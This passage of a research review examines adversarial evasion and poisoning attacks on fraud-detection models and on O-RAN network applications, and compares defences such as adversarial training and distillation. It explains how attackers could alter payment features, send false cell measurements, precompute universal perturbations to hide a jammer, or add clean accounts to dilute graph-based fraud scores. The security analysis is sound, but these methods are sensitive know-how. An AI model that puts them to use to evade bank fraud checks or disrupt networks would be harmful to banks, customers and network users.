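The three families of model are a neural network with two hidden layers, the boosted-tree model XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the fraud probabilities from the neural network, XGBoost and a logistic regression. The main attack, CAPGD, is a white-box method that follows the neural network's gradient for ten steps. It can move each feature by at most 0.1, which for a numerical feature means a tenth of a standard deviation. If loan amounts had a standard deviation of $8,000, the attack could change an amount by up to $800.

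One step of the attack with projection and masking is

x ← repair(limit(x + m · Δ))

Here Δ is the change computed from the gradient. The mask m is 1 for each feature the attacker controls and 0 for the others, so multiplying by it cancels the forbidden changes. "Limit" brings each feature back to within 0.1 of its original value, and "repair" restores the dataset's main rule. Projection without masking is the same step without m.

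For loans, the repair recalculates the instalment from the amount A, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months t:

instalment = A · r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

If the attack changes the $10,000 loan to $9,500 and its instalment to $300, the repair keeps the new amount but sets the instalment to $315.54. For categories, it puts a 1 in the column with the largest value and a 0 in the rest, so the card at (0.9, 0.1) becomes a Visa again. The mask lets a borrower alter the requested amount or the stated income, but not a credit-bureau record.

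### Opposite results for loans and payments

The table shows what CAPGD did to the undefended neural network. The last three columns count the valid records on which the model changed its decision. The counts include fractions because they are averages of three runs.

| Dataset | PR-AUC, no attack | PR-AUC, unconstrained | PR-AUC, masked | Valid changes, filtered | Valid changes, projection | Valid changes, masked |
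|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.412 | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.501 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

On the Lending Club loans, an attack that follows the validity rules throughout produces 2,832.3 valid successes, more than a tenth of the roughly 26,800 loans in the test set. Running an unconstrained attack and then filtering out the invalid loans leaves only 3.7 successes. That makes the model look almost safe, but the low count reflects how bad the unconstrained attack is at producing valid loans. It is little evidence of how the model would perform against an attacker who tries to produce them.

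Masking, which freezes some features, raised the number of changed decisions on valid records from 2,071.0 to 2,832.3, but it didn't make the attack stronger. With projection alone, the attack changed about 2,830 decisions in total, practically the same number as with masking, though only 73.2% of them were on valid records. Masking probably kept the attack away from fields such as the number of open accounts, where it had been breaking rules that the instalment repair doesn't fix.

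The loan result has some weaknesses as evidence about fraud. The dataset records defaults, and someone who defaults may have applied honestly. Zeng and colleagues included it for its detailed rules and its clear split between what borrowers and lenders control. The model also performed poorly before the attack, with a PR-AUC of 0.308, compared with about 0.20 for a random ranking. FraudBench counts a changed decision in either direction, so the 2,832.3 may include good loans that the attack turned into predicted defaults, which no borrower would want.

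Masking had the opposite effect on the IEEE-CIS payments. Out of about 11,800 payments in the test set, projection alone gave 93.7 valid successes, but the number fell to 4.3 when the attacker could change only the features a payer controls. PR-AUC recovered to 0.412, close to the model's 0.433 without an attack. The effect on the simulated Sparkov payments fell between the two, with masking reducing the count only from 17.0 to 13.0.

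The anonymous card payments served as a control. They had no rules to check, so filtering made no difference, and the attack didn't change any decisions. PR-AUC fell from 0.683 to 0.598, but it varied so much between the three runs that the fall means little. FraudBench's use of a tenth of each dataset matters most here, because it left only about ten frauds to test in each run.

### Whether the model relies on what the attacker controls

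Zeng and colleagues attribute the contrast to how much the features the model relies on overlap with those the attacker can change. A borrower can strongly influence the score from a loan model that depends heavily on the requested amount and stated income. A thief has much less influence when a payment model relies mostly on the payment company's internal records.

A few easy changes can be enough to evade a model if they affect the right features. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) found this in models that detect fraudulent websites. The models separated legitimate sites from fraudulent ones almost perfectly, yet successful evasions relied on the same few features, which were influential and easy to change. The study's measure of how concentrated these evasions were on three features was above 0.78 for every model and reached 0.96 for logistic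 regression.

The 4.3 on IEEE-CIS probably understates what a thief could do, because the attack could never change a category. It could move each column by at most 0.1, so a category encoded as (1, 0) could only become (0.9, 0.1), which the repair turns back into (1, 0). A real thief can change categories by using another device or registering a new email address.

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, tested those changes on the same payments data. They replaced the distance limit with a dollar budget and let the attacker change the device type for an estimated $0.10, the email domain for $0.20 and the card type for $20. With a budget of $10, the attack succeeded 45% of the time on average across a logistic regression, a boosted-tree model and a neural network. Since $10 doesn't cover a new card, the attack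 changed only the device type and email domain. A budget of $30, which also covers a card, raised the success rate to 57%.

The models in that experiment depended heavily on the three fields. Without them, average accuracy fell from 75.5% to 68.5%, on a test where random guessing would score 50%. But these were fairly weak models, and the attacker could submit trial payments freely and see the model's score each time. Kireev and colleagues also treated the three fields as independent of everything else. A real bank could find a switch to a new device suspicious because it has never seen that device used with the card.

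Cartella and colleagues also tried their attacks on IEEE-CIS. They left out the figures for lack of space but reported results similar to those on German loan applications, where every attack succeeded. Their attacks were designed to keep changes small but had no fixed limit like FraudBench's 0.1. Results on IEEE-CIS thus range from almost no successful attacks to nearly complete success, and much of the difference probably comes from what each experiment let the attacker change. FraudBench's limit is not based on money, and Zeng and colleagues themselves call for budgets based on money and profit.

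### Tree models and defences

The 2,832.3 and 4.3 figures are both for a neural network. CAPGD needs gradients, so the attack was not tested with projection or masking on XGBoost, the kind of model that banks are more likely to use.

FraudBench instead tested XGBoost mainly with Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random changes and keeps those that help. This attack ran only in the unconstrained and filtered versions, and the order of the models on IEEE-CIS reversed between the two. Without constraints, the neural network had the highest PR-AUC at 0.109 and XGBoost had the lowest at 0.037, about the level of a random ranking. After filtering, XGBoost had the highest at 0.548, followed by the ensemble at 0.516 and the neural network at 0.432.

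Filtered scores can mostly reflect how well a model handles ordinary payments, so the filtered ranking doesn't show that XGBoost resists attack. When all of CAPGD's altered payments failed the filter, FraudBench reported a filtered PR-AUC of 0.433 for the neural network, exactly its score without an attack.

Results from a second black-box attack, HopSkipJump, are another reason for caution. The attack uses only the model's decisions, and FraudBench ran it on only some of the datasets because it is slow. On the card payments, it reduced XGBoost's PR-AUC to 0.002, while Square Attack had left it at 0.774.

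The benchmark also compares three defences. Adversarial training adds attacked examples to the neural network's training data. Input clipping moves any value more than three standard deviations from the average back to that limit before it reaches the model. The third defence replaces the neural network with the ensemble. The table gives PR-AUC under attack, with projection and masking wherever the dataset has rules.

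| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Input clipping | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| Card payments (unconstrained) | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

Adversarial training did best on the three datasets with rules. On the loans and the IEEE-CIS payments, the adversarially trained model scored slightly higher under attack than the undefended model did without an attack. But the test favoured this defence, because training used the same attack at the same strength. The defended loan model also scored 0.316, which isn't far above the 0.20 of a random ranking.

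Input clipping didn't help on any dataset, and on Sparkov it made the result much worse. The attack changes numbers by only a tenth of a standard deviation, so it rarely pushes them out of the permitted range. But clipping alters genuine extreme values, such as an unusually large payment, which may be what the model needs to detect a fraud.

The ensemble had the highest score on the card payments, where there are very few frauds to test, but on IEEE-CIS it fell to 0.030, slightly worse than a random ranking. The reason is unclear, because the same protocol had barely affected the neural network on its own, and the ensemble also contains boosted trees, which have no gradient for CAPGD to follow. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that several models are safer than one.

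### What a card thief can learn

FraudBench limits what the attacker can change, but its main attacker still knows everything about the neural network. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues argue in their review, *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, that a card thief's lack of knowledge is just as important as the limits on what the thief can change.

A thief normally can't see some of the fraud model's inputs, such as the card's history and the recent fraud rate at a shop's payment terminal. The same purchase can therefore pass on one card and fail on another, so the thief learns little from a refusal about which part of the payment to change.

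Approvals can also mislead a thief, because an investigator may examine an approved payment later and block the card. If the thief has already copied the payment on other cards, the bank may block those as well. The bank also updates its model as customers' habits change, which makes the thief's older observations less useful. The thief can't simply test faster, because automatic checks limit how often anyone can use a card.

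These obstacles depend on how many cards the thief has. The review considers an attacker with an unlimited supply, who could use each card once, so a later block wouldn't matter. This attacker could also gather results faster than the bank changes its model and estimate how the histories of stolen cards usually vary. The review leaves open how many cards a realistic attack would need.

The masked result on IEEE-CIS supports part of this argument. Even an attacker who could read the whole neural network and every feature of the payment changed only 4.3 decisions. A thief who knows less should find it even harder to succeed with the same small changes. But thieves can make larger changes than FraudBench allowed, including changes of category, and the dollar-budget experiment suggests that these can have a large effect.

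The Lending Club result is consistent with the review because loan applicants differ from card thieves. They know much of their own financial history and don't need a stolen card to apply, so limits on what applicants can change may offer little protection, as in FraudBench.

FraudBench can't test the arguments about delay and changing models. It treats each dataset as a fixed collection of records, with no order in time, and its attacker doesn't lose a card after a failed attempt. In a doctoral thesis, Lunghi (2025) found that common attacks struggle against card-fraud detection because they assume a different kind of attacker. Lunghi also modelled fraudsters' knowledge using real industrial data, and found that they know little about the cards they steal. The thesis concludes that attacks designed for these conditions are still possible, and gives FRAUD-RLA as its example.

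Banks can lose money by misjudging the threat in either direction. The review warns that underrating it may leave a bank's model open to a new attack, while overrating it may lead the bank to give up accuracy for protection it doesn't need and miss more ordinary frauds or block more honest customers. FraudBench's figures could lead to both mistakes. The unconstrained attack cut PR-AUC on IEEE-CIS by 83%, but small changes to the features a payer controls did almost no damage, so a bank that looked only at the first result could overrate the threat. On the Lending Club loans, the filtered count of 3.7 could lead a lender to underrate it, because that count leaves out thousands of valid attacks.

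## How can false measurements mislead the software that runs a mobile network?

An attacker inside a mobile network may be able to change all of an xApp's input, whereas a card thief can change only part of a fraud model's input. This is because the xApp doesn't observe radio conditions itself but relies on KPMs that other equipment has measured, sent and stored. An attacker could alter them at any of those stages.

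### Where false data gets in

A cell reports its own load and signal quality, so whoever controls its software can make it report anything. *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework* (Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues, 2025) also considers an attacker who intercepts the E2 link and alters reports on their way to the RIC. Mayhoub and colleagues include phones as another possible source of false data, because phones send the network their own signal measurements.

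The near-real-time RIC stores the reports in a database that the xApps share. A malicious xApp with permission to write to that database can change another xApp's input without tampering with a cell or a link. O-RAN's rules are meant to restrict such access, but *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* (2025) assumes an attacker with full read and write access. It cites the O-RAN Alliance's own security group, which observed that the databases lacked robust access checks. The paper's attack leaves the numbers unchanged and replaces letters in network messages with lookalikes from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "С" for a Latin "C". The text looks the same to a person, but the model's input has changed.

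Someone outside the network with a radio transmitter can't edit any of these records, but can change the conditions that the network's equipment accurately measures. In *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing* (2026), the attacker has no access to the base station's internal data but uses jamming to make transmissions fail. Those failures lower the reward from which the slicing controller learns.

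Researchers have studied some of these routes more than others. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026) maps published experiments onto the O-RAN architecture and finds many attacks on machine-learning models but significant gaps elsewhere. The experiments with the most detailed results involve a cell that reports false measurements and a malicious application.

### A cell that lies about itself

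*Rogue Cell* (2025) connects a simulated network of six cells and 50 phones to the O-RAN Software Community's open-source RIC. The attack targets traffic steering, which the RIC splits between several applications. One identifies a phone whose service has deteriorated. Another uses the KPMs that the cells report to predict how fast the phone's connection would be in its current cell and in each neighbouring one. The traffic-steering xApp compares the predictions and orders a switch if a neighbouring cell has a faster predicted connection.

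In a hypothetical example, the model predicts 6 megabits per second for a phone in its present cell, 8 in cell B and 5 in cell C, so the phone should move to B. If C sends false KPMs that raise its predicted speed to 9, the phone moves to C instead and gets a slower connection than it had before. Nobody has tampered with the model or the xApp, and both have worked as designed.

The attacker has to find out which false KPMs will raise the prediction. In the attack, which the paper calls APATE, the attacker tests changes to the cell's KPMs on a substitute for the prediction model, then reports the altered values to the real RIC.

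The attack raised the average number of phones allocated to the dishonest cell from 4.27 to 10.61. *Rogue Cell* describes this as 248.5% more phones, but the increase is about 149%, because 10.61 is 248.5% *of* 4.27. An even split of 50 phones over six cells would give each about eight, so the attack took the cell from below an even share to above it.

If a separate company owned a cell and the operator paid it by traffic, the company could make money from false reports that attract more phones. An attacker who wanted to cut phones off could also use false reports to attract them and then give them poor service. Both motives make more sense in a network with cells from several owners than in one where a single operator buys, installs and controls everything.

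### Eighty false alarms, or several hundred

*Rogue Cell* also tests a detector called MARRS. It is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild the original. It learns what normal reports look like across the whole network, so it should rebuild genuine reports well and false ones badly. MARRS raises an alarm when a rebuilt report differs greatly from the original.

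MARRS classified 99.2% of the reports correctly. It caught every false report, for a recall of 1, so its only mistakes were false alarms about genuine reports. Its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was 95.8%. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number with a maximum of 1, was 0.978.

The honest reports that MARRS wrongly flagged made up 0.8% of all the reports in the test. The published precision and recall imply that about 18% of the reports were false, so MARRS wrongly flagged about 1% of the honest ones. At that rate, an operator that received 10,000 honest reports a day would get roughly 100 false alarms.

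Few live networks would have anywhere near 18% false reports. If MARRS caught 10 false reports among 10,000 honest ones but also wrongly flagged 0.8% of the honest ones, only 10 of its 90 alarms would be real. Alimohammadi and colleagues say that equipment typically sends KPMs once a second, or 86,400 reports a day from a single cell. If 0.8% of those were wrongly flagged, that cell alone would set off about 690 false alarms a day.

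*Rogue Cell* also describes a rule that uses a sequence of reports rather than each one separately, and this rule removed the false alarms in the test. Waiting for a sequence gives the attacker a little more time, and an attacker who knew the rule might mix accurate reports with false ones.

Alimohammadi and colleagues report a much lower false-alarm rate for their own detector. It runs as an xApp and checks KPMs before other xApps read them, examining ten consecutive records for each phone. In an emulated network with 50 phones, it detected 98% to 99% of the false records and wrongly flagged only 0.01% to 0.02% of the genuine ones. At one record per second each, 50 phones produce 4.3 million records a day, so that rate would mean about 430 to 860 false alarms daily.

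The crude attack in that test inflated the average and spread of a phone's KPMs by factors of 1.2 to 1.5 and was not designed to evade the detector. Alimohammadi and colleagues point out that the emulator also left out signal fading, interference and other radio effects. In a live network, these effects would make genuine KPMs fluctuate too. The researchers warn that a detector whose training data lacks such variety could raise more false alarms or miss slow, stealthy changes.

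### The malicious xApp of 2024

The best-known early test of a malicious xApp is in *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN* (Chiejina, Kim and colleagues, 2024). Earlier work had mostly listed possible threats or used simulations. This team built a small 4G/5G network using real radio equipment, with a base station, a phone, a jammer and a near-real-time RIC.

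The target was an xApp that detects jamming of the phone's signal. One version reads spectrograms, which are pictures of radio energy at each frequency over time. The other reads four KPMs, including the signal quality and the share of data blocks that arrive with errors. If the xApp finds no jammer, the base station packs as much data into the signal as it can. If it finds one, the base station adjusts the amount of data to the conditions so that fewer blocks fail.

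The malicious xApp tries to hide the jammer. It takes the latest spectrogram or set of KPMs from the shared database, alters it with the fast gradient sign method or a five-step version of it, and puts it back before the target reads it. This is a white-box attack because the malicious xApp has a complete copy of the target's model.

Before the attack, the spectrogram model was 98% accurate and the KPM model 97.9%. With a maximum change of 0.1 to each input, accuracy fell to 0% and 3.7%. Random guessing between two answers would be right about half the time, but the attack reversed nearly every answer. Even in an example with a limit of 0.03, a person can see the difference between the original spectrogram and the altered one.

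The attack also harmed the phone's connection. In a 180-second test with the jammer on for the second half, throughput fell and more blocks failed. The one-step attack did slightly more damage than the five-step one, probably because it was faster and more often changed the newest data before the target read it.

As a defence, Chiejina and colleagues used distillation, which trains a second model to imitate the softened answers of the first. A classifier turns its internal score *z* for each answer into a probability:

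P(answer i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature. If "jammer" scores 4 and "no jammer" scores 0, the model gives "jammer" a probability of 98% at T = 1 but only 60% at T = 10. The first model, called the teacher, trains at a high temperature. The second, the student, has the same structure and learns mainly from the teacher's less certain probabilities, with a small weight on the true labels. This is meant to make the model smoother, so that a small change to the input is less likely to change the answer.

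Distillation restored accuracy under attack to 96% for spectrograms and 98.3% for KPMs, and throughput returned to about its normal level. It did better than adversarial training, but the comparison was uneven because Chiejina and colleagues trained that defence only on examples altered by at most 0.02, then tested it against changes up to five times as large.

### Copying the target by watching it

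A malicious xApp would rarely have a copy of a neighbouring xApp's model, so Gajjar and colleagues studied in 2025 how much an attacker could do by watching. According to their slides, their malicious xApp can only observe the target's inputs and outputs and add noise to the input. It can't query the target or see its design or training data.

To attack the spectrogram xApp, the researchers first collected 3,000 pairs of inputs and decisions. They trained the surrogates, several neural networks of different designs, on these pairs and stopped training each one when it no longer improved.

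With a surrogate, the attacker could calculate a separate change for each spectrogram, but this is too slow. Even the fast gradient sign method took 1.4 seconds per spectrogram on one surrogate, MobileNet, and 4 seconds on another, DenseNet. The attack would have missed 64.5% of the spectrograms with MobileNet and 87.5% with DenseNet, which implies that a new spectrogram arrives about every half second.

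Gajjar and colleagues solved this by calculating one change in advance and adding it to every input. Such a change is known as a universal perturbation. It has to satisfy two conditions:

‖u‖ ≤ ε and Pr[C(x + u) ≠ C(x)] ≥ 1 − ζ

Here u is the perturbation, ε is its maximum size, C(x) is the model's decision on input x, and ζ is the share of inputs on which the decision may stay the same. The second condition requires adding u to change the decision on most inputs.

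In a made-up example, an xApp reads only signal quality and reports a jammer whenever it is below 10 decibels. The attacker has collected three jammed readings of 7, 9 and 5, and looks for a single change, u, to add to all of them, starting from 0. The reading of 7 needs an extra 3 to pass as normal, so u becomes 3. The reading of 9 already passes with that change. The reading of 5 reaches only 8, so the attacker raises u to 5. All three readings now pass, and so will any later reading of 5 or above. If the limit ε were 4, the attacker would have to reduce u to 4, and the xApp would still report a jammer at the reading of 5. The real method does the same with thousands of inputs, and uses the surrogate to find each extra step.

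The attacker does the calculation beforehand, so it can take as long as necessary. During the attack, the malicious xApp only has to add the stored numbers to the latest data, which it can do within the one-second limit.

### Hiding a jammer

The table shows how well universal perturbations from different surrogates worked against the spectrogram xApp at ε = 0.5, the largest value tested. "Agreement" is the share of decisions on which the surrogate matched the target before any attack.

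| Surrogate | Agreement with the target | Target's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Same design as the target | 98.9% | 35.8% |
| DenseNet | 99.6% | 37.3% |
| MobileNet | 82.8% | 59.8% |
| Single-layer network | 62.3% | 72.0% |
| ResNet | 98.8% | 76.4% |

Guessing the target's design would have given an attacker very little advantage over using DenseNet. But a surrogate that closely matches the target doesn't always produce a strong attack. ResNet matched the target almost perfectly, yet its perturbation was the weakest, behind even that of a single-layer network that got more than a third of the decisions wrong. An attacker who can't test on the real target wouldn't know which surrogate would work best. Under the attack's selection rule, the attacker uses the surrogate that agrees with the target most often, which happened to be the right choice here.

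The perturbations were also much larger than in the 2024 study. At an ε of 0.1, the DenseNet version left the target 98.8% accurate, while the white-box attack in 2024 cut accuracy to 0% at the same limit. The two studies trained their models on different spectrograms, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that an attack is much less effective when it has to use one precomputed change made on a copy.

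Gajjar and colleagues then ran the attack over the air, on a testbed much like the earlier one. The xApp failed to recognise the jammer, so the base station kept packing data into the signal at a fixed rate, more blocks arrived with errors, and throughput fell. The team reported both effects as distribution curves, without averages. The slower attack, which calculates a new change for every spectrogram, did less harm because the xApp sometimes read unaltered data. The radio test used MobileNet, so it didn't include the strongest universal perturbation in the table.

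This attack hides interference, so it needs a jammer near the phone as well as a malicious xApp in the RIC. Half of the 3,000 spectrograms used to copy the model also contained interference, so the attacker would have to transmit it while preparing the attack or wait for someone else to. The damage also depends partly on how the testbed responds to the xApp. Commercial base stations normally adjust how densely they pack data continuously as signal quality changes, without waiting for an xApp to report a jammer.

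### Switching off cells at the busiest time

The second target was a power-saving rApp. In the test network, each large "coverage" cell overlaps with two smaller "capacity" cells that add speed when many people are connected. The rApp switches capacity cells on or off based on the share of resource blocks in use. The attacker wants it to make a particular one of its six possible decisions, such as turning off both capacity cells while they are full.

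Gajjar and colleagues built a *targeted* universal perturbation, which pushes inputs toward one chosen decision. They trained and tested the model on 40 days of load measurements, recorded every 15 minutes in a real city's network. With ε at 0.5, the perturbation built using the best surrogate model produced the chosen decision 68.8% of the time and any wrong decision 90.0% of the time. Using the target's own model instead of a surrogate raised these figures to 78.6% and 95.3%.

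Smaller changes worked far less well. At an ε of 0.1, the same surrogate got the chosen decision only 14.6% of the time. Larger changes didn't always work better. With DenseNet as the surrogate, the success rate was 1.7% at an ε of 0.1, zero at 0.2, 44.6% at 0.3 and 32.4% at 0.5. Gajjar and colleagues think this is because the software cuts off values outside the permitted range, which can spoil a carefully balanced perturbation.

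If the model's inputs run from 0 to 1, as they often do, an attack with an ε of 0.5 could make a cell that is using 80% of its resource blocks appear to be using 30%. Other records, such as the number of connected phones, would contradict that figure, and an operator that compared them could notice the discrepancy.

An rApp has minutes to decide, so an attacker can calculate a separate perturbation for each input. One such method produced the attacker's chosen decision more often than the universal perturbation did, but it took almost 30 minutes for 500 inputs. That might be fast enough for a few cells but not for thousands.

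The researchers measured the effect on service with Keysight's RICtest, a commercial emulator that imitates phones and cells and sends their measurements to a RIC. The emulated network had three coverage cells and six capacity cells. When the attack switched off two capacity cells at peak load, the phones connected to them moved to the coverage cell, which couldn't serve everyone at the previous speed, and downlink throughput dropped suddenly. As with the xApp, the researchers plotted the result as a curve but didn't state a percentage.

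### Defences that raise the price

Gajjar and colleagues tested distillation and adversarial training against their attack and found adversarial training more effective, the reverse of the 2024 study's result. They counted an attack on the spectrogram xApp as successful once accuracy fell to 50%, and measured the average distance between the original and altered inputs needed to reach that point. Their figures imply a distance of about 0.19 without a defence, 0.24 with distillation and 0.35 with adversarial training. The attack still succeeded in every case, but with adversarial training it needed changes nearly twice as large as with no defence.

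Gajjar and colleagues think distillation failed because it mainly hides the gradients an attacker would follow, and an attacker with a surrogate model can follow the surrogate's gradients instead. This is plausible, although the ResNet result shows a close copy isn't enough on its own.

Adversarial training probably did better than in 2024 because its training examples were better. The team altered each of 1,500 normal spectrograms at seven strengths, from 0.02 to 0.5, and trained the model on all 10,500 altered versions plus the originals. On the power-saving rApp, adversarial training again gave better protection overall, though distillation worked better against small changes. But the altered examples came from the same surrogate design that the attacker used. Adversarial training had a similar advantage in FraudBench, and a defender who had to guess the attacker's method might do worse.

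### How much access the attacks need

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue Cell | Control of a cell's reports; a substitute for the prediction model | Simulator with six cells and 50 phones, linked to real RIC software |
| Chiejina and colleagues | An installed xApp; write access to the shared data; a copy of the target model; a jammer nearby | Radio testbed with one phone |
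| Gajjar and colleagues, xApp | An installed xApp; sight of the target's inputs and decisions; write access to its inputs; a jammer nearby | Radio testbed with one phone |
| Gajjar and colleagues, rApp | An installed rApp; sight of the target's inputs and decisions; write access to its inputs | Emulator with nine cells |

An attack through a cell that reports false KPMs requires the least access to the RIC, because cells normally report KPMs to it. The attacker still has to take over a base station, or own one that the operator has connected, and know enough about the prediction model to build a substitute.

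The attacks by Gajjar and colleagues are harder than the term "black-box" suggests, because the attacker must first get an application installed with permission to alter another application's data. They argue that operators could grant such permission by mistake, and cite a configuration error that exposed the locations of Virgin Media O2's customers in Britain. That error shows that operators make mistakes with access, but it didn't involve a RIC. Their more convincing example is an rApp whose official purpose is to clean and combine KPMs for other applications. It would have a legitimate reason to write the data those applications read, so the attack wouldn't require a configuration error.

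An attacker with this much access might not need to fool a model. Gajjar and colleagues cite research in which a properly signed xApp used unprotected functions of the E2 interface to manipulate scheduling directly. With false KPMs, the harmful command comes from a trusted application, so the culprit is harder to find. Whether that is worth the months of preparation depends on how closely the operator monitors each application's commands, since the direct attack is simpler if nobody checks them.

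The radio testbeds are good evidence on timing, because they show, with real radio signals and software, that a malicious xApp can read, change and replace data before another xApp uses it. They are poor evidence on the scale of the damage, because their networks had only one phone and no neighbouring cells to take over the traffic. The two studies also share a senior researcher, Vijay Shah, the interference xApp and much of the testbed's design, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

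Simulators and emulators can include many cells and phones, but their results depend on which parts of a real network they model. The emulated network in the power-saving test had no safeguard to overrule a decision to switch off a full cell. A live network could have a fixed rule against that, or an engineer who sees the drop in speed and turns the cells back on. Still, the power-saving rApp is the target closest to what operators now use, since most applications known to be live are rApps.

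## Can attackers corrupt what these models learn?

Banks record undisputed payments as legitimate. If a fraud gets past the model and draws no complaint, the bank itself adds it to the training data as an example of normal behaviour, so the thief needs no access to that data. *AdvBench*, Biarese's master's thesis from 2022–23, points out that a successful evasion attack is therefore also a poisoning attack at any bank that retrains regularly.

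Repeated small frauds could shift what a bank treats as normal. In a very simple invented example, a bank's model uses only payments to new payees, and its limit is halfway between the average legitimate amount and the average fraudulent one. With 100 legitimate payments averaging €400 and 50 frauds averaging €2,000, the limit is €1,200. A gang then makes 20 payments of €1,100 that nobody reports. Because they are counted as legitimate, retraining raises the legitimate average to €517 and the limit to €1,258. Another 20 unreported payments, this time of €1,250, raise the limit to €1,311 after the next retraining.

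The size of the shift depends on how many legitimate payments the bank has. With 10,000 legitimate payments instead of 100, the first 20 frauds would raise the limit by only 70 cents. Real fraud models may be easier to shift, because a decision tree scores each payment based on similar ones. A few dozen false examples could matter if honest customers rarely make payments like them.

Complaints can reverse the attack. If the victims report the first 20 payments, the bank relabels those payments as frauds. The average fraud falls to €1,743 and the limit to €1,071, which is lower than before the attack. The gang therefore has to make its money before the complaints reach the training data.

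An undetected fraud can also make the thief's later payments harder to detect, even if the model isn't retrained. Many features compare a payment with the customer's history, which now includes the fraud. If a customer usually sends €200 but a thief has already sent several payments of €800 from the account, a payment of €1,000 looks less unusual.

### Two months against thirty customers

*Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) describes the most detailed experiment on bank data. The Milan researchers extended their 2020 surrogate attack over two simulated months, using real transfers from an Italian bank and mostly artificial frauds. In each simulation, the attacker had malware on the devices of 30 customers and could read their past payments.

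As in 2020, the attacker tests each draft payment on a surrogate model trained on older transfers from the same bank. If the surrogate flags the payment, the attacker now lowers the amount and tries again. The surrogate rejected about nine in ten drafts. The attacker sends the rest, waits for the bank to retrain, then tries larger amounts. The "greedy" version raises amounts by up to 175% a round, and the "conservative" version by up to 75%. Once the bank flags a payment, it protects that customer and the attacker gets nothing more from the account.

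The table gives averages of three simulations of the greedy plan, with retraining every two weeks. The first three columns of results are for an attacker who knows nothing about the bank's model.

| Fraud model | Money stolen | Victims the bank protected | Median days until detection | Money stolen with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest plus anomaly detector | €62,549 | 84% | 10.0 | €279,612 |
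| Random forest | €65,107 | 91% | 10.3 | €347,093 |
| Logistic regression | €238,913 | 70% | 4.0 | €871,092 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | €264,530 | 71% | 9.7 | €468,046 |
| Neural network | €273,443 | 60% | 5.4 | €488,120 |
| Support vector machine | €349,876 | 57% | 4.5 | €1,029,231 |

The random forest did best among the single models, as in the 2020 study. Boosted trees, which many banks use, lost four times as much money. These differences are noisy, though, because each simulation picked its victims at random and some customers have much more money to steal than others. For example, an attacker who also knew which features the bank used stole less from the XGBoost model (€190,480) than the one who knew nothing.

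The published figures imply that this damage came from about 96 frauds that got past the XGBoost model in each simulation, averaging roughly €2,750 each. That is 0.02% of the 476,000 payments in the dataset. With this model, the amount stolen nearly doubled each week on average.

The experiment can't show that poisoning caused that growth, because it has no comparison run in which the bank kept its old model while the attacker followed the same plan. The plan raises the amounts in any case, and each accepted fraud immediately changes the victim's payment history. Paladini and colleagues also found no substantial difference between weekly and fortnightly retraining. If retraining on the frauds let the attacker steal more, doing it twice as often should probably have increased the amount stolen.

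They report one exception. Against the neural network, an attacker with full knowledge stole between €728,843 and €913,697 when the bank retrained weekly, nearly double the amount stolen with fortnightly retraining. This could be poisoning, but the attacker also raises the amounts after each retraining, so weekly retraining allows more increases in two months.

The simulated customers also never notice missing money and report it. The €264,530 works out at about €8,800 per victim, yet the bank protects a customer only when its model flags a payment. In real life, some victims would call the bank, and their complaints would stop the thefts and correct the labels. The simulation also assumes that the bank retrains its model automatically, while the banks in the ECB's workshops tested each new version before using it.

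Biarese later ran similar simulations with more attack methods. Attackers stole far less with methods that followed a model's gradient than with methods that used only the surrogate's outputs, except when they knew everything about the bank's model. Biarese suggests this is because the surrogates used for the gradient attacks were less accurate copies of the bank's model.

### Changing the labels directly

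In some experiments, the attacker changes the labels directly instead of making payments. In *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025), poisoning cut an insurance-fraud model's recall from 88% to 47% and its accuracy from 97.2% to 74.5%. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI security in finance, reports that only 5% of the claims had to be mislabeled to cause this drop. It also cites an experiment in which flipping the labels on 10% of the samples raised losses by more than 130%.

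The insurance scores are inconsistent, however. Recall, accuracy and the published F1 score together determine what share of the test claims were fraudulent. That share should be the same before and after the attack, but the scores imply about 8% before and about 20% after, so the size of the fall in performance is uncertain.

A share of 5% is also large, about 250 times the share of undetected frauds in the XGBoost simulation. In the public card data, it would mean changing some 14,000 labels, nearly 30 times the number of frauds. A gang can create a few false labels with its own accounts, but changing thousands would normally take an insider with access to the records or a company that supplies the bank with labelled data.

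### Clean accounts around a gang

Some fraud models score an account by its connections as well as its behaviour. They treat accounts as points in a graph and payments as links between them. A graph neural network combines information about each account and its neighbours, which can expose a group of money mules whose payments look harmless individually.

Extra accounts can dilute that evidence. For example, a model might give each account a suspicion value, average it with the values of the account's direct contacts, and flag any average above 0.5. If three mule accounts with values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 all pay one another, each has an average of 0.8 and is flagged. The gang then opens four ordinary-looking accounts with values of 0.1 and links all seven accounts to one another. Each account now has an average of 0.4, so the model flags none of them.

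Choi, Kim and Whang (2024), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, turned this idea into an attack called MonTi. The attacker chooses new accounts and links so as to

minimise Σ 1[account t flagged as fraud], using at most Δ new accounts and η new links

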